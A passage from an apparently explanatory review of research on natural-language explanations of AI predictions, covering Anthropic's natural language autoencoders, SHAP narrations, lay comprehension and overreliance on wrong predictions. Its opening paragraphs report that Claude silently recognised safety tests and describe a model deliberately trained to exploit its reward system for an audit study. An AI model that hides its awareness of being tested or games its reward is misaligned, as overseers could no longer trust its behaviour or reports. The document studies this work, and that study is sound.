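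The researchers interpret the second result as evidence that the description captures what Claude believes. Šekrst and Geld argue that the added numbers might simply act like a new instruction in the prompt. In their view, the experiment shows that the activation affects the answer, but not that "belief" is the right word for it. The wording matters because Anthropic's announcement for a general audience, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), promises to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", which is more than the tests establish.

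The descriptions also seemed to reveal when Claude recognized a safety test without mentioning it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions indicating that Claude recognized the test, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned it. The signal weakened when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the activation only registered that a prompt looked artificial.

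In a more practical test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Its training included documents about a made-up Oxford study of those flaws. With the verbalizer, the agents could identify the cause without access to the training data, and some descriptions even named the study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the study. As in Li and colleagues' reversed test, the name could have come from the verbalizer itself rather than the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters for a claim about what the model was computing at a particular word.

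More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful for such audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and improved results by making several changes, including using activations from multiple layers and positions. Results on all their evaluations improved early in training, but some later got worse. Reconstruction normally keeps improving as training continues, so a developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction score could end up with a worse tool for audits.

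A description can be useful before anyone has shown that it is faithful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

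## Do people understand prose better than charts?

Lay readers usually prefer prose to charts and feel they understand it better. Few studies have tested whether they do, and the results are mixed. Papers often present readers' ratings as evidence of comprehension, so it helps to distinguish four outcomes. The examples in the table are for the refused loan applicant.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example |
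|---|---|---|
| Preference | People choose between formats or rate them. | "I'd rather have the letter than the chart." |
| Perceived understanding | People rate their own understanding. | "I understand why the model put my risk at 70%." |
| Tested comprehension | People answer questions with known answers. | The applicant correctly answers that their credit history lowered the risk. |
| Trust | People rate their confidence in the prediction. | "The 70% is probably right." |

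An inaccurate letter could score well on three of these measures. If it listed the "critical" credit history as a factor that raised the risk, the applicant might still like the letter, feel well informed and trust the estimate. Only a question about the credit history would show that they had learned something false.

### Readers like the stories

Martens and colleagues asked 66 lay readers and 36 data scientists whether SHAPstories were convincing interpretations of a model's predictions. Lay readers answered yes 93.2% of the time and data scientists 77.8%. The table shows the percentage who agreed with four further statements. The data scientists answered once for themselves and once with a general audience in mind.

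| Statement about the stories | Lay readers | Data scientists, for themselves | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are easy to interpret | 92.4 | 61.1 | 91.7 |
| They increase confidence in one's understanding | 79.7 | 38.9 | 91.7 |
| They speed up understanding | 87.5 | 44.4 | 88.9 |
| They are a valuable addition | 92.2 | 61.1 | 83.3 |

The data scientists, recruited from the researchers' own network, thought the stories would help other people much more than themselves. They also somewhat overestimated how much confidence lay readers would gain.

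The lay readers in this survey saw only the feature values and the story, not the SHAP chart, so they couldn't compare the two or notice if the story had reversed the direction of an effect. The 93.2% is therefore not evidence that narratives are more convincing than charts, although *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the share of cases in which people found the narratives more convincing than the explanations alone.

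Another survey suggests that a text can be convincing without much evidence behind it. It used the stories about misclassified photographs, such as the lighthouse that a classifier mistook for a missile. The 82 participants wrote their own explanation of each mistake and then compared it with one by GPT-4. They found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases when GPT-4 had been told which change to the picture altered the label, and in 66.8% when it hadn't.

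Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, compared prose with charts in a pilot study. Twenty people saw SHAP explanations of six predictions about house prices and student performance, each as a narrative and as a bar chart. Twelve preferred the narratives overall, four preferred the charts and the rest had no preference. On a five-point scale, the narratives scored higher on every statement reported. The gap was smallest for "I understand how the algorithm works" (4.44 against 4.07) and largest for whether the explanation was detailed enough (4.17 against 2.99).

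The researchers had selected the narratives they rated best. Their rating scale gave extra points for comparisons with the average and for explaining what might have caused a feature's contribution. So some of the detail that participants appreciated may have been reasons the language model added.

Neither Martens and colleagues nor Zytek and colleagues tested whether readers noticed unfaithful text. Readers may well miss it, since Feustel and colleagues' lay raters preferred a language model's SHAP answers to templates even though the model made mistakes about directions. Lay readers fairly consistently prefer prose, but their preference is little evidence that the prose is right.

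### Is it the wording or the numbers?

A narrative and a chart often differ in content as well as format, because the narrator leaves out some features and adds context. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of content and format. They took predictions for fictional patients from QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk, and showed them to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

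They compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1. For each feature $i$, Occlusion-1 replaces the patient's value with that of a healthy 40-year-old, leaves everything else unchanged and measures how much the predicted risk falls:

$$e_i = f(x) - f(x_{i \to \text{baseline}})$$

One 65-year-old smoker had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Her difficulty swallowing had an attribution of 30.8 percentage points, so without that symptom the prediction would have been about 1.1%. This kind of attribution is easier to explain than an average over many combinations, but these attributions don't add up to the prediction as SHAP values do. The six shown for this patient total 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk.

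Every participant saw SHAP charts. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as text. The paper describes no language model, and each line of text followed the same pattern, as in "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)", so the text was closer to a template than to a narration. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

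| Rating | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding, public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Perceived understanding, medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |
| Trust, public | 4.82 | 5.06 | 5.41 |
| Trust, medical students | unclear | 6.03 | 5.66 |

The missing figure is probably a misprint. The paper gives it as 6.73 but also reports that students trusted the SHAP charts least.

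Replacing a SHAP chart with a chart from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, made almost no difference to how well members of the public felt they understood the explanation. Putting the same Occlusion-1 numbers into text raised their perceived understanding by about a point, which suggests that format mattered more than content for them. The medical students, however, felt they understood the Occlusion-1 chart and text about equally well, perhaps because they were more used to reading charts.

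Rago and colleagues didn't include a text version of SHAP in their study because they doubted that anyone could put SHAP values into readable text without misrepresenting them. Developers who narrate SHAP tables take that risk, and this experiment can't show whether their text helps readers.

### Adding a language model's text to a chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested the effect of adding text by a language model to charts. They recruited 128 people online and gave them seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and defective circuit boards, each with a chart or image from an explanation method such as SHAP or LIME. Participants went through all seven twice, once with the chart or image alone and once with added text by GPT-5.6 Sol, in an order that varied between participants. After each scenario, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they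 understood the predictive model and how much they trusted its prediction.

| Rating | Chart alone | Chart and text | Gain | Standardized gain ($d_z$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The gains come from unrounded figures. To standardize them, the researchers took each person's average change $D$ and divided the mean of these changes by their standard deviation:

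$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{SD}(D)}$$

If the changes followed a bell curve, a $d_z$ of 0.47 would mean that about 68% of participants felt they understood more with the text and 32% felt they understood less.

The result seems robust. Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and the gains were similar among the 75 participants who passed every attention and honesty check. Gains were slightly larger in an earlier test with 63 other people and texts written by GPT-4o.

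But none of the ratings had a right or wrong answer, so a participant who believed a false text would have counted as a success. The texts were fairly long, at about 200 words for the circuit board, yet people spent only about 5% more time on pages with text, a difference that may be due to chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or many of them may have skimmed it.

The texts also contained information that the charts lacked. The prompt instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to include any accuracy improvements reported in the original research, so the circuit-board text included the fact that such images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it is unrelated to putting an image into words. Perceived understanding rose most in this scenario.

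People who rarely used explanation tools gained more than those who used them often. This finding is less reliable than it looks, because 59.4% of participants said they used such tools at least once a week, which is hard to believe of people recruited from the general public. Some of them may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

Nearly all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the charts or given them an "illusion" of understanding. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

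### Questions with right and wrong answers

The best evidence that narration improves comprehension comes from a survey that Martens and colleagues added to a later version of their paper. They asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and to answer four questions about a model's credit decisions, once with a SHAPstory and once with a SHAP chart. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for the last question, where it shows how often people made the same decision as the model.

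| Question | Story | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8 | 33.8 |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7 | 48.5 |
| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Would you grant the credit? | 44.1 | 44.1 |

The 50-point gap on the first question is far too large to be chance. But the SHAPstories prompt requires a summary at the end of each story, so readers may have found the answer by matching the last sentences to the options. People with the chart had to work out a summary themselves. Providing a summary is useful, but the question doesn't show whether story readers could have explained the decision in their own words.

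The question about changing two features is a poor test because SHAP values can't answer it. Even if Martens and colleagues found the right answers by rerunning the model, the stories may have encouraged readers to draw an unsupported conclusion that happened to be correct. The evidence for this gap is also weaker than the evidence for the first. Martens and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a test that looked only for an advantage for stories. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

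The question about matching statements comes closest to testing reading comprehension, and its six-point advantage could easily be chance. Each question also used different applicants for the story and the chart, so the applicants may account for some of the differences.

The same survey shows that people's impressions can differ from their performance. When asked about speed, 72.1% favoured the stories, but participants took on average 10.6% longer to answer with a story than with a chart. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no evidence that the stories made people faster.

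Rago and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking participants to choose the correct definition of an explanation's percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Among the public, about 32% chose correctly for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1. Among medical students, about 24% chose correctly for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1. These percentages are converted from the odds in the paper. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than chance, even though the instructions above each Occlusion-1 explanation included almost the same definition as the correct option.

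Most participants could still pick out the most important feature. In four attempts, 72% of the public and 86% of the students did so at least three times. They could find the largest number without knowing what it measured. The definition test results combine charts and text, so they don't show which format is easier to understand.

Lukassen and colleagues used language models as stand-ins for lay readers and asked them to judge how large the error in an electricity forecast would be. Given SHAP values and figures on past performance, the models chose the right category 41.7% of the time. When a narration was added, their accuracy was almost unchanged at 39.2%. But the test is weak evidence about comprehension, because a reader who always chose "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the language models in any condition.

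### Better comprehension can reduce trust

Text often raises trust, as it did in Truss and colleagues' experiment and among the public in Rago and colleagues' study. Higher trust is only good if the model deserves it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 non-experts charts from five explanation tools and asked about loan decisions. The comprehension questions had correct answers, and covered points such as which feature counted most and which factors pushed the model towards a refusal.

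Many of the models were biased, and the better people understood the models, the less they trusted them. The researchers attributed the lower trust mostly to people noticing the bias, which clearer charts helped them do. For example, charts that stated the size of each effect made bias easier to detect.

Kaufman and colleagues could raise trust either by making the model fairer or by changing the chart so that people noticed less bias, even though the model was just as biased and comprehension hardly changed. Their experiments included no prose, but the same problem applies to a letter. If a lender's model relies on something unfair, a faithful letter should make the applicant trust the model less. A developer who chose the letter with the highest trust rating might therefore reject the faithful one.

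A convincing narrative doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In an experiment with 320 people, Marusich and colleagues found that narratives didn't make decisions more accurate than a prediction alone did, though the language model in that experiment was explaining its own predictions.

### Should readers get both?

A developer can send the applicant a chart as well as a letter. *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) tested text descriptions paired with UpSet plots, which show how many items belong to each combination of several groups. These plots showed data rather than explanations of a model. People answered questions more accurately with a plot and a text description than with the text alone, and 57 of 83 preferred having both. Prose may therefore be a useful addition to a chart but a poor replacement for it.

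Most of the evidence for combining prose with charts to explain models comes from user ratings. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes an earlier study in which adding a ChatGPT summary to a LIME or SHAP chart "significantly enhanced user comprehension". That study measured how understandable people found the display, not whether they could answer questions about it. In *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results in Diabetes Risk* (2026), 12 users rated the combination of graph and text 4.67 out of 5 for helpfulness and the bar chart 3.75 for clarity. Users with only an elementary or middle-school education initially struggled with the charts and relied on the text. Users with a background in accounting or business preferred the bar chart to a pie chart because it made precise comparisons easier.

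Readers who rely on the text this way are unlikely to use the chart to check it. The text may also influence what other readers see in the chart. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on combining text with charts, cites an experiment in which a caption's wording affected the message people took from a chart. Researchers could test whether a chart protects readers from a faulty narration by placing a correct SHAP chart beside a letter that reverses one effect, then asking whether the applicant's credit history had raised or lowered the risk. Neither Martens and colleagues nor Truss and colleagues tested such a mismatch.

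## Does fluent prose make people rely on wrong predictions?

A narration can match its SHAP table exactly and still do harm if the prediction is wrong and the text persuades someone to follow it. A refused applicant, for example, might not challenge a wrongful refusal. Researchers have mostly studied decision-makers. Suppose a loan officer makes a provisional decision on each application, then sees the model's prediction with a narration and decides again. When the officer and the model disagree, there are four possible outcomes.

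| | Officer switches to the model's decision | Officer keeps their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | appropriate reliance | underreliance |
| Model is wrong | overreliance | appropriate self-reliance |

Two rates summarize the table. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) covers the top row and relative positive self-reliance (RSR) the bottom row:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to a right prediction}}{\text{disagreements where the model is right}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{rejections of a wrong prediction}}{\text{disagreements where the model is wrong}}$$

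An officer with good judgement about the model would score close to 1 on both. Overall accuracy can stay the same even when these scores change. Suppose the officer disagrees with the model 100 times, and the model is right in 60 of those cases. Given only the prediction, the officer switches to the model's answer in 45 of the 60 and keeps their own in 10 of the other 40, so RAIR is 0.75 and RSR is 0.25. With a narration, the officer switches in 51 of the 60 but keeps their own answer in only 4 of the 40, so RAIR rises to 0.85 and RSR falls to 0.10. The officer makes 55 correct decisions either way, but with the narration there are six fewer cases of underreliance and six more of overreliance.

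### A chatbot for loan decisions

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) ran a similar experiment with 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. Another also had a dashboard with SHAP values, a counterfactual and three other types of explanation. Two groups got the same explanations from chatbots with fixed menus, and one of these chatbots also compared the explanations with the participant's own reasons. The last group typed questions to GPT-4, which answered by running the explanation tools and putting the results into words, as a narrator does. The table gives averages in per cent.

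| Participants received | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35 | 57 | 62 |
| Dashboard | 50 | 29 | 65 |
| Chatbot with menus | 60 | 23 | 67 |
| Chatbot with menus that compared reasons | 52 | 26 | 64 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48 | 11 | 63 |

All four ways of presenting explanations made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct decision. There was less evidence of a benefit, since only the first menu chatbot raised RAIR significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by always following the model.

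GPT-4's group had the lowest RSR, but prose was not the only cause. The dashboard alone lowered RSR by 28 points, and the GPT-4 group scored another 18 points lower. The 18-point gap was statistically significant, but He and colleagues report no significant difference between GPT-4 and the menu chatbots. They also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. Each person saw ten applications and the model was right 70% of the time, so each person's RSR score is based on only about three wrong predictions.

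The people who used GPT-4 spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, yet they were worse at identifying the features with the largest SHAP values. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to think they understand something better than they do. Participants who felt they understood more did overrely more, but this correlation doesn't show that the feeling caused the overreliance. Mistakes in GPT-4's answers could also have contributed.

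### Doctors and chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text explanations with visual ones. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, all shown with a model's suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and 70% of these suggestions were right. Participants saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a saliency map added (a heat map of the regions that influenced the model), 20 with a text explanation added and 20 with both.

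The model, which was trained on radiology reports, wrote the text from the X-ray and its own suggested finding, not from the saliency map. The experiment therefore tests how prose affects a reader's decisions, but not what happens when a language model describes another method's output.

When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, because the persuasive text also helped in some cases where the suggestion was right. Participants thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

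Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the suggested finding was right. An explanation can describe a real shadow on the lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease. When a wrong suggestion came with a fairly correct explanation, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than when they had no explanation.

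A faithful narration of a wrong credit prediction could mislead in the same way. A loan officer who checks the 48-month term and the low savings against the application will find that both match. That may make the officer more confident in the prediction, though the check shows only that the narrator copied the facts correctly.

Combining the map with the text worked best when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. This benefit remained significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, though some of their other results did not. When this pairing was reversed, the combination seemed to lower accuracy by 3.9 points compared with no explanation, but this could be chance (p = 0.06). A hospital can't show the combination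 only in the favourable cases without knowing in advance which suggestions are right.

Text can increase reliance on wrong predictions even when people also see a heat map. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026), people identified dog breeds with a heat map, either alone or with an explanation by GPT-4o. The text increased confidence but not overall accuracy, and people accepted more wrong predictions with it. In the X-ray study, however, participants with both text and a map did about as well on wrong suggestions as those with the map alone. Medical training may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

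### Expertise and persuasive wording

In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, narratives also made people follow predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction about a person's income or a student's results, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation that GPT-4o had written. The effect was small, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3% of the variation in reliance. It appeared even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas loan officers may not find out for years.

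Expertise seems to offer some protection against relying on wrong predictions. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, and its answer with a language model's explanation lowered it by 21.1%. When the AI was right, its answer helped laypeople more with an explanation than without one.

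The physicians resisted wrong suggestions better. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the AI's answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to Digital Health Insights, the explanations did help physicians judge when to be confident. This is useful because a doctor who knows a diagnosis is doubtful can order another test.

MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that laypeople in this study found vague or generic explanations more convincing. If the same is true of credit decisions, a sentence like "Your savings also played a role" would be hard to check against a SHAP table and unusually convincing.

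### Sixty forecasts and 2,730 judgements

Lukassen and colleagues tested narrations of SHAP values directly in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but with language models as readers. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 narrate each of 60 weekly forecasts of a French household's electricity use. Texts produced this way had scored highly for quality in their earlier study. The same two models then acted as lay readers and made 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

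In four of the experiments, readers estimated the size of a forecast's error or predicted how the forecast would change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with a narration divided by the odds without one, so 1 means no difference. It is adjusted for how hard each forecast was to judge, so it doesn't exactly match the ratio calculated from the percentages.

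| Task | Without narration | With narration | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the error | 41.7 | 39.2 | 0.83 (0.47–1.48) |
| Same task, in a comparison with placebo texts | 45.0 | 47.9 | 1.24 (0.68–2.28) |
| Predict the effect of changing three inputs | 53.3 | 57.9 | 1.37 (0.79–2.37) |
| Estimate a new forecast's error after five examples, with or without narrations | 36.4 | 40.5 | 1.86 (0.75–4.61) |

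The second row's figures come from a Bayesian version of the analysis. Every interval includes 1, so none of these experiments found a reliable gain. But the intervals are wide, and the last one is compatible with narrations more than quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. Lukassen and colleagues also calculated the probability that the effect was too small to matter. They required 95% to conclude that it was, and no task reached 50%, so the experiments don't rule out a benefit.

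Each placebo text was a real narration of a different week's forecast, used to test whether readers' confidence came from a narration's content or simply from having one. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.81 without a narration, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with a placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text raised confidence, whatever its content.

These results are too weak to support that conclusion. The placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the three averages are so close that the experiment can't rule out a difference between real and placebo texts. The two readers also responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right narration but only to 3.71 with a placebo, whereas GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the right narration and rose to 4.09 with a placebo. In the first experiment,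 most of the increase in confidence came from adding the SHAP values and figures on past performance, and the narration did not increase it significantly further.

### When the narration vouches for a bad forecast

The fifth experiment produced the clearest result. The researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with extreme values, about a fifth below the lowest on record in cold months and about a fifth above the highest in warm months. They reran the forecasting model and SHAP on these inputs and had the language models narrate the results. The readers then judged whether each forecast was reliable.

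| Inputs | Correct without narration | Correct with narration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Altered | 30.0% | 15.0% |

With altered inputs, the odds of a correct answer were about three times as high without a narration as with one. The narration's effect differed between ordinary and altered inputs (interaction odds ratio 0.12, interval 0.04–0.37). This is the only one of the study's main comparisons whose interval excludes 1.

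Nearly all of this evidence comes from one reader, DeepSeek-R1, which recognized 55% of the unreliable forecasts without a narration and 29% with one. GPT-4o recognized only 5% without a narration and 1% with one, so the narration could not lower its rate by much.

The prompt used by Lukassen and colleagues asked the narrator to tell users how much confidence to place in the forecast, and supplied the model's average past performance. In the paper's sample narration of an ordinary week, GPT-4o wrote "You can reasonably trust the prediction", though that forecast was 15.7% too low. The researchers used the same prompt for the altered inputs, where average performance was no guide to accuracy. Readers may have been following this explicit reassurance, which is a simpler explanation than fluent prose making strange inputs seem reasonable. Repeating the experiment without asking for a confidence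 assessment would help separate the two explanations.

These results matter directly to developers who have one language model act on another's narrations, but they don't measure how often a loan officer would make the same mistake. A person may skim the text, ignore it or remember a similar customer. The readers' confidence scores were also written by a language model, so they don't measure a feeling of confidence. Lukassen and colleagues think people could be even more susceptible to fluent text. The human experiments make this plausible, but the researchers also cite evidence that language models are unreliable at checking numbers, which could make the models worse than people at this task.

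### Helping readers notice mistakes

Explanations can also help people catch errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several explanation formats. Physicians who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its answer, and the reasoning helped them find and correct the model's mistakes. A list of possible diagnoses, which doctors often use themselves, didn't have the same benefit. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news article about the study, such lists made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

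As in the X-ray experiment, the diagnosing model wrote its own explanations. A physician can check each step of the reasoning against the patient's case, but a SHAP narration has no such steps. A loan officer can learn from the narration that a long loan term raised the predicted risk, but not whether this applicant will repay.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer might reduce overreliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* therefore mentions designs that require an initial judgement. Requiring one is sensible but not sufficient. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues decided first, and those who used GPT-4 still gave up most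 of their correct decisions. The chatbot that compared people's reasons with the model's didn't significantly improve their reliance either.

Telling people how uncertain a prediction is seems more promising. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this information improved people's decisions, and another in which explanations didn't. They also cite a comparison of ways to reduce overreliance on language models, in which a permanent disclaimer tended to help people rely on the answers more appropriately.

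Lukassen and colleagues recommend showing a warning about unusual inputs separately, before the narration, so that the prose can't obscure it. In their own experiment, a program could have produced this warning by checking inputs against the highest and lowest past consumption. This would have caught all 60 cases, because the altered values for the previous week were outside that range. A lender could similarly check whether an applicant's income is higher than any in the training data.

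A range check can't detect a wrong prediction about an ordinary applicant. For those cases, the lender could show the outcomes of similar past predictions above the narration. If 30% of past borrowers with a predicted risk of about 70% had repaid their loans, the officer would know that if everyone with this score were refused, three in ten of them would have repaid, however convincing the reasons in the text.
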